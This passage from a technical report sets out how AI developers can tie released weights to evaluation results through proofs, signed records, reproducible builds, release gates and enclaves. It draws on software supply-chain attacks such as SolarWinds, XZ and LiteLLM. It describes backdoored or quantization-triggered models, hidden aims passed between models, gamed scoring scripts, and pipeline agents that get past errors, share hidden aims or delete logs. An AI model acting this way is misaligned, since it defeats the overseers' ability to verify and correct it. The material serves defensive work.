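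Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a proof can cover so many equations. Each number in the output of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix is a sum of 8,192 products. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, or 13 rounds here, since 8,192 = 2¹³. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover must answer with a simple formula consistent with its earlier answers. A prover who started with a false sum will almost certainly fail. For operations that don't reduce easily to sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

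Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. The prover works with whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, which AI chips handle poorly, and has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to a proof of evaluation. It proves that the committed weights reach a claimed score on text an auditor has chosen. Xia and colleagues report that generating the proof takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model, and that the auditor can check it in less than half a second. But the score is a training objective, such as prediction error, which is a poor measure of safety.

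Other systems prove that answers came from the model, and testers can then score those answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives a proving speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100. *Sable* (2026) compares proving times per weight per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If proving time rises in proportion to the number of weights, those figures give a rough estimate of the time needed for the example model and a test suite with 5 million tokens of answers.

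| System | Largest model in the comparison | Picoseconds per active weight and token | Estimate for the 70-billion-weight example, on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 30.2 | 122 days |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 0.56 | 2.3 days |
| Sable, dense models | 32 billion | 0.48 to 0.75 | 1.9 to 3.0 days |

The estimates don't show which system is best, because the systems used different GPUs and prove different things, and Sable's proofs don't hide the weights. But the estimates do suggest that the computation required no longer rules out proving a test with short answers. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the same text. That is a lot to add to every customer request, but it may be acceptable for one evaluation. With 50 GPUs, the FlashProve estimate for the example falls to about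 an hour.

Checking the proofs is also manageable. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, a Chinese news report, that a proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on a home computer. At that rate, 10,000 answers would require 190 GB of proofs and 47 hours of checking. An outsider could check a random sample instead. If 5% of the proofs were invalid, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one invalid proof.

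The proof's limited coverage is now a bigger problem than the computation it requires. FlashProve works with a whole-number version of the model, but most developers serve models with floating-point arithmetic. Song points out that the two can diverge on long texts or when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores. As with quantization, a result for one version doesn't automatically apply to the other. The FlashProve measurement in the table also used texts of 1,024 tokens, and an agent's work on a long task can be many times longer.

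Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks the floating-point calculation directly, but only at random points. It is designed to catch providers who save money by serving a cheaper model. At its default settings, a provider can get just under half of the calculation wrong in every response and still produce valid proofs. One 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds about 0.1% of the example model's weights, so these proofs wouldn't reliably catch an edit to it.

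*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the proving time for a 7-billion-weight model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by relying on weaker assumptions. Its proofs reveal some of the weights and intermediate values, so the method doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep them secret.

The results from all these methods must also be linked to the release manifest. The commitment in a proof is usually not the SHA-256 digest in the manifest, so comparing the two can't show whether they came from the same files. The developer has to calculate both from the same files, preferably in front of an auditor or inside an enclave, and sign a record that lists them together. For a model with openly published weights, enclaves and proofs are mostly unnecessary, because outsiders can hash the files and run the tests themselves.

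### How a record can mislead

Outside evaluators often reach a model only through an online interface, so they can't see which weights, number format or hidden instructions the server used. They can compare the model's answers with reference samples, but Song cites evidence that such tests fail when a provider substitutes another model in 20% of requests or fewer. A developer could also route only requests from the evaluator's account to a better-behaved model. As noze observes, a server log shows that a request took place but not which weights handled it.

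An evaluator that tests a model through an interface and never sees the digest of its weights shouldn't sign a statement about that digest. It should record the interface's address, the account, the dates and the results. The developer can then sign a separate statement giving the digest of the weights the interface served on those dates. Readers will see that the connection between the results and the signed files depends on the developer's word.

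A developer can also carry results over from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose it tests the checkpoint with digest 9c41…, trains for another day to fix a formatting problem, and releases the new checkpoint under the old name with the old scores. The new files have a different digest, so the evaluation record doesn't match them, but a publishing script that looks up results by name wouldn't detect this. The developer may have good reason to think that a day's training changed little, but it should say so in a new signed record and rerun at least the safety tests.

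Someone could alter the test software instead of the model. A one-line change to a scoring script could make it count every answer that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if harmful instructions follow. The record should therefore include digests of the questions, the scoring code and any AI model that judges the answers. An enclave would report the altered script's digest accurately, but a reader would detect the change only by comparing that digest with the one the auditor approved.

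An accurate record can still mislead if the developer ran the test several times and published only the best result. The evaluator can prevent this by entering each run and the model's digest in a public log before the run starts, then adding the result or the reason for stopping.

### Safety cases that outsiders can replay

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Signed evaluation records make that evidence traceable, and one proposal would also let outsiders reproduce it. The developer would include a digest in the name of every deployed version and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output. It would run its published safety tests inside an enclave that records and signs complete transcripts. It would also deposit the weights with a third party, to be made public under conditions set in advance, such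 as when openly available models exceed this one on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the weights and repeat the tests. Until the weights are public, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm selected answers.

Exact replay takes a lot of computing time. As with a merge, small rounding differences can occur, and here a single changed token can alter everything after it. Song cites a software library that prevents these differences across machines but makes calculations 58% to 98% slower on a single GPU. Outsiders could instead repeat the test without exact replay and check that the scores agree within the expected error, but this wouldn't confirm that the original transcripts were complete. Tests that use live websites may be impossible to repeat at all.

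Publishing complete transcripts could help someone cause harm if they include answers about weapons or computer attacks, and it would let developers train on the questions. The developer could instead publish only the transcripts' cryptographic digest and let vetted auditors read the contents, but most outsiders would then have to rely on those auditors.

The deposit is the most contentious part. It creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal. Publication is irreversible, and the condition for it relies on tests that may have missed a dangerous ability. Confirmation would also come late, perhaps years after people started using the model. Vetted auditors could get much of the benefit sooner by replaying the tests in an enclave, without anyone publishing the weights.

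Replaying the tests can confirm that a developer reported its results honestly, but not that the tests support its conclusion. If the original tests missed a backdoor, the model would pass them again.

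## Protecting the build pipeline: lessons from software

Signatures and evaluation records depend on the programs that merge, quantize and package a model. Software companies have faced the same problem for longer. Attackers have broken into build pipelines, the automated jobs that turn source code into a finished product, and shipped code that engineers had not reviewed.

### Where the shipped software stopped matching the source

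At SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, intruders altered the source code only while a build was running. They first breached the company's network on September 4, 2019, according to The Hacker News (2021). CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program they later left on a build server. Every second, the program checked for a running build of SolarWinds' Orion product. When it found one, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, which in ordinary software means hidden code that gives an attacker access to the computer. It restored the original file after the build. Before the swap, it compared digests, because the wrong file could have broken the build and led engineers to investigate.

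SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update (Krebs on Security, 2021). The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, and SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred received further malware. The intruders went undetected for about 15 months after that first breach, until the security company FireEye investigated an intrusion into its own network in December 2020. SC Media reports that two earlier customer support inquiries appear, in hindsight, to have been related. Rebuilding Orion from the stored source on a clean machine and comparing the two builds would have exposed the swap, provided that two untampered builds would have matched.

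In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package used across Linux, a line added during packaging appeared in the release archives but not in the public repository (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). It started a script that unpacked hidden code from two files disguised as test data. Those files were in the repository, but a reviewer could not have read them. The script acted only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package for one type of Linux system. Freund thinks this restriction was meant to hinder investigators.

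Freund had noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then, going by the dates in Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the first bad archive had been public for about a month. It had spread mostly to pre-release versions of Linux. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but rebuilding from the archive would not have, because every rebuild would have included the same backdoor.

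Ultralytics is a machine-learning library with almost 60 million downloads. In December 2024, an attacker got four malicious versions of it published on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first tampered with a cache, a store of files that build jobs reuse to save time. The project's own pipeline then built and published two malicious versions with genuine attestations. The attacker published the other two, which had no attestations, using an old access token that the project had never cancelled.

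Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first compromised version stayed up for about 12 hours and the second for one hour. According to Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024), users discovered the compromise when they noticed that the published code differed from the repository, and one reported a processor running at 100%. The package was mining cryptocurrency. Comparing the packages with the source would have caught the first two versions before release, and rejecting packages without the usual attestation would have stopped the last two.

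### Attacks on AI software in 2026

LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' AI models, was attacked twice in 2026. In March, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a compromised security scanner called Trivy exposed the project's publishing token. The attacker used the token to publish two versions that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM's developers list their shared build environment as a contributing cause.

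FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that one of the compromised versions contained a file that ran automatically. According to LiteLLM, the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, as well as 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not exclude the compromised versions. Comparing the package with the tagged source, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends, would have caught the change, and running the scanner where it could not reach the token would have prevented it.

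LiteLLM then built a new pipeline with isolated environments, described in its *Security Update* (2026). In October an attacker got around it using a key that someone at the company had accidentally published in May. It was a master key for a system that runs AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key. It still worked 136 days later, and the attacker used it to take a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all the company's code repositories.

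Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) reports that the attacker also stole two engineers' tokens, then tried to make the release system fetch its source from a different repository. That change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) identifies the substitute repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen.

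LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. An outside researcher reported the bad version 26 minutes after it appeared on PyPI, and PyPI blocked it 77 minutes later. Copies packaged for servers stayed up for about two and a half hours. The attack did not affect customers on the private enterprise version.

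LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. In November the company stopped using a stored signing key, which makes key theft less useful but would not have stopped the October attack, because the pipeline itself did the signing. A second party rebuilding from the approved source would have got a different result, exposing the attack. An automatic check of the repository's exact name would also have caught it, if the owner's token could not switch the check off.

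Another attack, in May 2026, spread through the build systems of several projects. The security company Aikido discovered it. Adlam (2026) writes in *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's web-development packages in six minutes. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including software for using Mistral's AI models. As in the Ultralytics attack, the attacker had tampered with a build cache, but this time also took a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to get valid signatures through Sigstore.

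In these attacks on AI software, the attackers stole credentials or computing power. None of the published accounts describes altered weights. But a merge script often runs on a machine with dozens of Python packages installed, and a malicious package would have the same access to the weights as the script.

### The ByteDance intern

Tampering can also come from inside the company and begin before there is a finished checkpoint. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern for alleged code tampering. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that a Beijing court agreed to hear the case. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The court's agreement to hear the case did not mean it had found the allegations true.

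According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with the code of an internal model training project in June and July because of a dispute over how the company allocated resources. ByteDance says that this disrupted one research project but no official products or other business. Fortune (2024) describes Chinese social media posts that alleged up to $10 million in damage and said that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". The company's claims don't support either detail.

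None of these accounts explains how ByteDance found the tampering. If the allegations are true, checks on the finished weights would have come too late, since the training program would have saved and signed whatever the altered code produced. A better control is to let training jobs run only code that a second person has approved, and to record the code's digest when each job starts. Staff on one project should also have no write access to another project's jobs.

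### Isolation and the SLSA levels

An isolated build starts on a fresh physical or virtual machine. The build system fetches a fixed list of inputs, checks their digests, disconnects the machine from the network, runs the job and deletes the machine. The SolarWinds malware relied on a scheduled task that restarted it whenever the server booted, so it would have had to infect each new machine again. A build with no shared cache would also have blocked the first Ultralytics attack.

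SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades protections for the build pipeline. Its build levels cover both the provenance record and the system that produces it.

| Build level | Requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | Anyone who controls the build can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | One job may interfere with another or reach the signing key |
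| 3 | The service isolates jobs from each other and keeps signing keys away from build steps | The service may correctly build the wrong source |

The TanStack attack led to a dispute over what level 3 means. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the malicious packages had valid level 3 attestations. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the build service had not met the level's isolation requirements. Recipients could not have told these attestations from legitimate ones, so they need separate evidence, such as an outside audit, that a build service isolates its jobs.

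In LiteLLM's October attack, even a perfectly isolated service would have built the malicious code, because the attacker had changed the source specified for the build. The same could happen in the example release if someone pointed the merge job at the wrong checkpoint. To catch this, the checker has to compare the input digests in the provenance record with the approved ones.

### Rebuilding and comparing

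A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce identical files. Many builds are not, because programs insert the current time, record a folder's name or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers can remove these differences by fixing the date, folder and order. Two parties can then build separately and compare digests, which will not match if an attacker who controls only one of the build systems has altered its output.

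Both parties could still be using the same bad tool. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into instructions for a processor.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
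2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into that copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source.

The source of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new compiler built with the old one contains both changes, so reading the source won't reveal them. A reproducible build won't expose them either, because rebuilding the compiler with itself gives the same bad file each time.

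David A. Wheeler answered with diverse double-compiling, a method he published in 2005 and developed further in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It requires a second compiler, T, that does not contain the same attack. The checker uses T to compile the clean source of the suspect compiler, A. The result, X, should behave as the source specifies, though its bytes differ from A's because T generates different instructions. The checker then compiles the same source with X to produce Y.

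If A is reproducible and has not been tampered with, Y should match it bit for bit, since both come from the same source through compilers that behave alike. If A has Thompson's changes, Y lacks them and the digests differ. Wheeler used the method on real compilers, including GCC, and detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. To evade the check, an attacker would need to plant a compatible attack in T as well. A match shows that A corresponds to its source. The source could still contain an attack, but anyone could read it there.

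For a model release, the closest equivalent is a second merge program that someone else writes from the merge formula, without using the first program's libraries. The two programs may add numbers in different orders, so they should calculate at 64 bits and round once to bfloat16. Even if all their 64-bit results differed by one unit in the last place, each weight would have about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of rounding differently. A model with 70 billion weights would then have about a 0.2% chance of any mismatch.

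The same approach works for quantization schemes with fixed rounding rules. It is harder to apply to GPTQ because a second program would have to copy every detail of the method. A developer may have to settle for a second party compiling the usual program from reviewed source with a different compiler. This guards against a tampered copy of the program but not a flaw in its source.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

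Training is expensive to repeat, unlike merging and packaging. By a common rule of thumb, it takes six operations per weight for each token. If the example model learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A GPU performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours to repeat them. That would cost nearly $9 million at $2 an hour, and frontier runs can cost far more.

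Even if a developer paid for a second training run, a mismatch between the two sets of weights would not be evidence of tampering. Thousands of GPUs add numbers in varying orders, machines fail at different times, and small rounding differences grow over the run, so two runs can end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

An auditor could instead repeat short stretches of training between saved checkpoints. If the developer divides the run into 1,000 stretches, repeating ten of them costs 1% of the full amount, or about $88,000 here. But if someone tampered with only one stretch, the auditor has a 1% chance of picking it. The auditor must also allow for rounding differences, and a small edit could fit within that allowance.

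Exact comparison therefore has to begin at a signed checkpoint. The training program should sign the final checkpoint's digest as it saves the files, before any person or other program can write to them. Evidence about earlier steps has to come from access records, approved code, data checks and tests of the model's behaviour.

Software reviewers can also read source code, an advantage that model reviewers lack. Once the extra line in XZ's archives had been found, an engineer could follow it to the hidden code and work out what it did. PyPI advises projects to refuse binary files from contributors because people can't easily review them. A model release consists almost entirely of such files. If a weight changes from 0.0132 to 0.0134, comparing the two versions shows where the change is, but a reviewer can't tell its purpose by looking at it.

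Weight edits also lack some of the side effects that exposed attacks on software. The XZ backdoor slowed logins, and the compromised Ultralytics package used up processor time. A rank-one edit merged into a weight matrix adds no calculations, so users are unlikely to discover it through slower performance or higher power use.

Thompson's attack has a possible parallel in training. Developers use existing models to write code and training data for new ones, so a model with a hidden aim might try to pass it on, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. Wheeler's method has no direct equivalent, because training with a different assistant model would produce different weights even if neither assistant had a hidden aim. Developers can compare how the two resulting models behave, but they may miss behaviour that appears only with a narrow trigger.

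### Isolation and repetition in the example release

Some jobs need the protection of a second run, while others mainly need to be kept apart from the rest of the pipeline.

| Job | Isolation | What a second party does |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the final checkpoint | Only the training program can write to the folder | Confirms the signature and copies the files |
| Merge | Fresh machine, no network, inputs fixed by digest | Repeats it with a separately written program |
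| Evaluation | Read-only weights, no access to build machines | Scores the saved answers again and reruns a sample of tests |
| Quantization and conversion | Fresh machine for each version, no shared cache | Repeats every version the developer will publish |
| Packaging | Fresh machine, approved text files only | Rebuilds the package and compares the manifest |
| Signing | Separate machine that runs no build code | Sends its own digest for comparison |
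| Publication | Access to the publishing token but not the signing keys | Compares the public copy with the signed manifest |

The signing machine should sign only if the digests from both parties match. This check is useful only if the second party has different administrators, login accounts and build machines. The LiteLLM attacker could disable restrictions because one owner's token controlled all the company's repositories. If a similar token controlled both builds of the example release, an attacker with it could change both and produce matching digests.

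An outside company would be more independent than another team at the developer, but it would need access to the weights, which creates another opportunity for theft. If the weights are secret, a separate internal team is probably the better choice, and an outside auditor can inspect that team's machines and watch one of the rebuilds. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can repeat the quantization and conversion.

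The second merge, quantization and conversion read and write about 540 GB, which takes nine minutes at 1 GB a second. A scheme such as GPTQ may add hours of computation. This is a small delay for a model that took months to train, so the developer should keep the requirement even when in a hurry. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster, and the attacker's release was published under the relaxed rule.

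### When AI agents run the pipeline

LiteLLM's agent platform, an experimental system for agents that propose code changes, needed write access to certain repositories but held a token with all of the owner's permissions. In the example release, an agent that repairs the quantization script should get a token that works only for that script's repository and expires within about an hour, so that a token leaked in May would not work in October. The agent could then suggest a repair but could not start a release or read the signing key.

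An agent should also not improvise during a release. It can help write the merge or quantization script beforehand, and a person can review and test it. The release job then runs that exact script, identified by its digest, with no agent involved. If the job fails, it should stop. An agent that changes a setting to get past an error, even if it was only trying to help, may produce a working model that nobody approved.

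Two agents running the same model are a poor substitute for two independent parties, because they may make the same mistake, follow the same malicious instruction in a repository or share a hidden aim from training. Using models from two companies reduces this risk, but the same misleading comment in the code could still fool both. A short program that compares two digests doesn't have these weaknesses, so the final decision to sign should depend on that comparison and on human approval.

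Logs need protection from the agents too. The LiteLLM attacker deleted records of the stolen-token jobs within minutes, and later deleted records of the release. The pipeline should send each action to an append-only log that a different team manages. Anthropic runs so many agents that people can read only a tiny share of the flagged transcripts, so a developer can't count on a person noticing one bad command. Automatic rules can detect the few actions that matter most, such as a change to the merge job's inputs, a new signing permission or a deleted record, and halt the release until someone investigates.

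## Checking the files at publication and at loading

Signed files may wait in storage for weeks before the developer publishes them or a server loads them. A release gate is a program that compares the files with the approved records at both points and stops if they don't match. Google recommends verifying a model's signature when it reaches a public hub, when someone selects it for an application and when it becomes the starting point for further training. Other guidance covers loading in less detail. For example, the six controls for weights in the deployment phase of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* cover access, storage and encryption, but not comparing digests.

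### The order of the checks

The shipped 4-bit files in the example release have the root digest e07a…. The gate checks them in five steps.

1. It fetches the approved manifest from a separate store that neither the build system nor the publishing account can write to.
2. It verifies the manifest's signature and confirms that the signer is the expected key or account.
3. It hashes every file it is about to publish or load. A missing, extra or changed file counts as a failure.
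4. It looks for the required evaluation and build records for e07a…, and checks who signed them, which tests the evaluators ran and whether the results met the release standard.
5. It publishes or loads the same copy it hashed. If any step failed or could not finish, it does neither.

*Modelstamp* (2026) describes a checking tool that works in a similar order. It authenticates the manifest, compares the file's size and digest, compares the software environment, and only then loads the model, because some file formats can run code as they load.

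*BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in a model's memory components, tested this kind of gate on a full production checkpoint. The gate accepted the signed version and rejected the attacked one, identifying exactly the six matrices that the attack had changed. It would not have caught changes made after the check.

The gate also shouldn't fetch a substitute when a check fails. During the training of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), machines around the world hashed each checkpoint they downloaded, discarded it if the digest was wrong and tried the next available checkpoint. That suited a training run whose checkpoints soon went out of date. A server for a released model should instead keep running the last approved version or stay offline.

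### Files that change after the check

A gate may hash the files in a folder before a script publishes whatever the folder contains. Anyone with write access to the folder can swap a file between the two steps. The gate's log will still show a success, and the swap will be detected only if someone checks the hash of the published copy.

*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) proposes a method for company databases that also suits model files. The record of the check lists each file's digest instead of its location, and the publishing step hashes the files again before committing them. Storing each version under an identifier that nobody can reuse adds protection. In a test, the researchers changed a file after it had passed the check, and the system blocked its publication.

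Hashing the files again takes time, but developers can avoid much of the delay by hashing them as they download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the delay for 140 GB of files, the size of the example's source checkpoint. A plain download took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

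Checking the files only at download leaves a gap, because they then sit on a disk until the model server loads them. Kliukovkin's proposed design for the model-serving platform KServe gives the model server read-only access to that disk, but other programs running alongside it might still be able to write there. If only the model server restarts, it reads the files again without a new check. Checking each piece of the file as the server reads it closes this gap but adds more overhead.

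### Names that can point to different files

A name such as "latest" can point to different files from one day to the next. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined 1,668 public code repositories that load models or data from Hugging Face. They rated 1,618 unsafe and found only two that tied every download to a commit, which identifies one exact version of a repository.

Version tags can also be changed to point to different code. In March 2026, an attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags for a component of Trivy, the scanner involved in the first LiteLLM attack, to malicious code. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, this code ran before the normal scan, so affected jobs appeared to work normally.

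Unit 42 found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the original model's name. Its researchers did this with models listed on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms deployed the replacements, which gave the researchers access to the machines running them. Google now scans daily for models whose original owners' accounts no longer exist. A user who requested the original commit would not have received the replacement.

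If the gate logs digests as well as names, a name that has been moved to different files will appear with two digests. The log will also show stale caches and mirrors, because some servers will still report the old digest after an update. Developers are unlikely to give up caches, since in Kliukovkin's tests a server that already held the 140 GB files was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes for one that had to download them. The cache should therefore find files by digest, and the gate should check at each start that the digest is still on the approved list. Otherwise, a server could keep loading a withdrawn version whose signature is still valid.

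### Checks that fail without stopping the release

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks container images (packaged programs) before they run. It doesn't check separate weight files, but Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists four log messages that would be equally useful for a system that checks models before they run.

| Log message | What happened | Did the deployment go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
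| Blocked deployment | The image broke the policy | No |
| Dry run | The image broke the policy, but the check was in test mode | Yes |
| Fail open | The checking service was unavailable or too slow | Yes, with the result unknown |
| Breakglass | Someone used the emergency override | Yes |

The check blocks no deployments in test mode, so a team that counts only blocked deployments might conclude that nothing is wrong. Test mode helps when a company first introduces a gate, but it needs an end date. Kliukovkin proposes a similar "warn" mode and stresses that it does not guarantee integrity.

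The check has to fail when evidence such as a signature is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. The same rule lets the attacker block a server from starting if they damage its files. Kliukovkin accepts that trade-off. A developer can limit the disruption by keeping an approved version available elsewhere.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early version of a gate for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The gate stops a program from starting if the model it needs fails verification, but it checks only programs that carry a certain label when they are created. If someone leaves the label off, the gate skips the check and logs no failure. The developer should therefore compare the list of running servers with the list of successful checks.

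According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the system logs every emergency override, even when the image would have passed the check. That record is useful if an executive misuses the override. An override for a model release should require two people's approval, apply to a single digest and expire within hours. Most emergencies won't need one, since the developer can return to an earlier approved version through the normal check.

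### Changes made while loading

After the gate approves the files on disk, the server copies the weights into memory and may also change their number format, split them between GPUs or quantize them. Altered loading code could add a rank-one edit during this step, and the files on disk would still match their digests.

The manifest should therefore cover the loading program and its settings, and evaluators should test the model with both. After loading, a trusted program can also read the weights back from memory and compare them with a reference copy from a trusted run on the same type of machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports copying data out of a protected GPU at about 10 GB a second. At that rate, reading back the 40 GB version takes four seconds, and hashing it at 2 GB a second takes another 20.

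The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and includes that digest in the proof for every answer. Each proof therefore shows which weights the server loaded. The system relies on the hardware and the approved software to keep those weights unchanged, so detecting a later change would need another check. Monitoring the model's answers is a separate safeguard.

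### Open weights and access through an interface

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can hash the files, check the signature and repeat the tests. They also need the evaluation records to complete the fourth step of the gate, so the developer should publish them with the signature.

A customer who uses a model through an online interface can't check its files, and the provider, or a service that passes requests between companies, could substitute another model. On May 5, 2026, a program that had requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from the provider NEAR AI found that it was getting Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests providers daily. The program found this by comparing the two models' names, so it would have missed the substitution if the provider had kept the name DeepSeek-V3.1.

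Outsiders otherwise have to trust the provider or get evidence from an enclave. Apple, Google and Meta already run models on enclave hardware, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing a similar service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's service, which has a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

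The evidence has to apply to the customer's own connection. Cohere warns customers that the security details shown in its app don't prove which environment handled a particular request. To verify that, the customer's software must check the enclave's evidence itself.

### Systems that tie served weights to a digest

An enclave normally records the software it starts with, but a model server loads its weights later. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes how Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, includes the weights in that record. Tinfoil puts the root digest of the weights into the enclave's startup settings, which the hardware records and signs. A part of Linux called dm-verity then checks each 4 KB block of the weight files as the server reads it. If a block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

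dm-verity stores a 32-byte digest for each block, so the system takes up about 0.8% more storage. Reading the weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, so if the 40 GB version normally loads in 10 seconds, it would take about 18. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them and the model runs at full speed.

In Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the customer's software verifies the hardware's signature, compares the recorded measurements with those in a public log, and confirms that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested enclave before it sends a prompt. Anyone can also recalculate an open model's root digest from the published weights, but with a private model, customers can confirm only that the digest hasn't changed.

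Tinfoil still relies on a name that can later point to different weights. Its router, which passes requests to the right model, accepts the latest release in the repository assigned to that model. It would therefore accept a new release with different weights, although the public log would show the change. A customer who needs one exact version should compare the digest as well.

When the weights are secret, *Attestable Audit* (2026) adds a publicly inspectable server that hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the enclave's signed evidence. Outsiders can match that hash to an auditor's certificate of test scores, as with the enclave audits described earlier.

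Asad and Grunseid found that running a model in an enclave on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs reduced its speed by 1% to 3% with good settings and 30% to 40% with poor ones. They didn't measure startup time or test whether the protection withstands attacks. One B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, enough for the example's 140 GB source checkpoint.

In a snapshot of the public registry, only one of 22 models from four providers passed every automated check that applied to it. Several others failed because the service timed out or no longer offered the model, so the low pass rate overstates the security problem. But one group of models ran on development software that let the operator log in to the protected machine. The operator could then change the weights after loading, and the hardware would still sign an accurate record of the startup software.

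A provider could also keep two valid logs, showing one to auditors and the other to customers. To prevent this, the system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), which logs disclosures of user data, lets users verify that the service writes to the same log they read. A log of model digests needs the same protection.

At least one announced system has not reached this stage. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

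### A signed version with no evaluation record

Suppose the developer of the example release plans to publish the 4-bit version on a Friday morning. Two parties have repeated the conversion and got the same digest, e07a…. The release team has put the signed manifest in the approved store, expecting the safety tests to finish overnight, but the test server crashes before they do.

The gate finds the manifest and a valid signature from the right account, and all the files match. The build record leads back to the source checkpoint, 9c41…, which refused 475 of 500 harmful requests and has the committee's approval. But e07a… has no evaluation record, so the gate stops.

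The model passed its tests in its 16-bit version, so those results don't show how the quantized version behaves. If quantization reduced refusals by 68 percentage points, as in the worst case described earlier, the refusal rate would fall from 95% to 27%. An attacker could also have prepared the 16-bit model to become harmful when quantized. In both cases the signature would be valid and the two conversions would match, so the evaluation is the only one of the gate's checks that could reveal the problem.

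The gate also can't distinguish a result that is missing because a server crashed from one that an evaluator withheld because it was bad. It should treat both as missing records, whatever explanation comes with the files.

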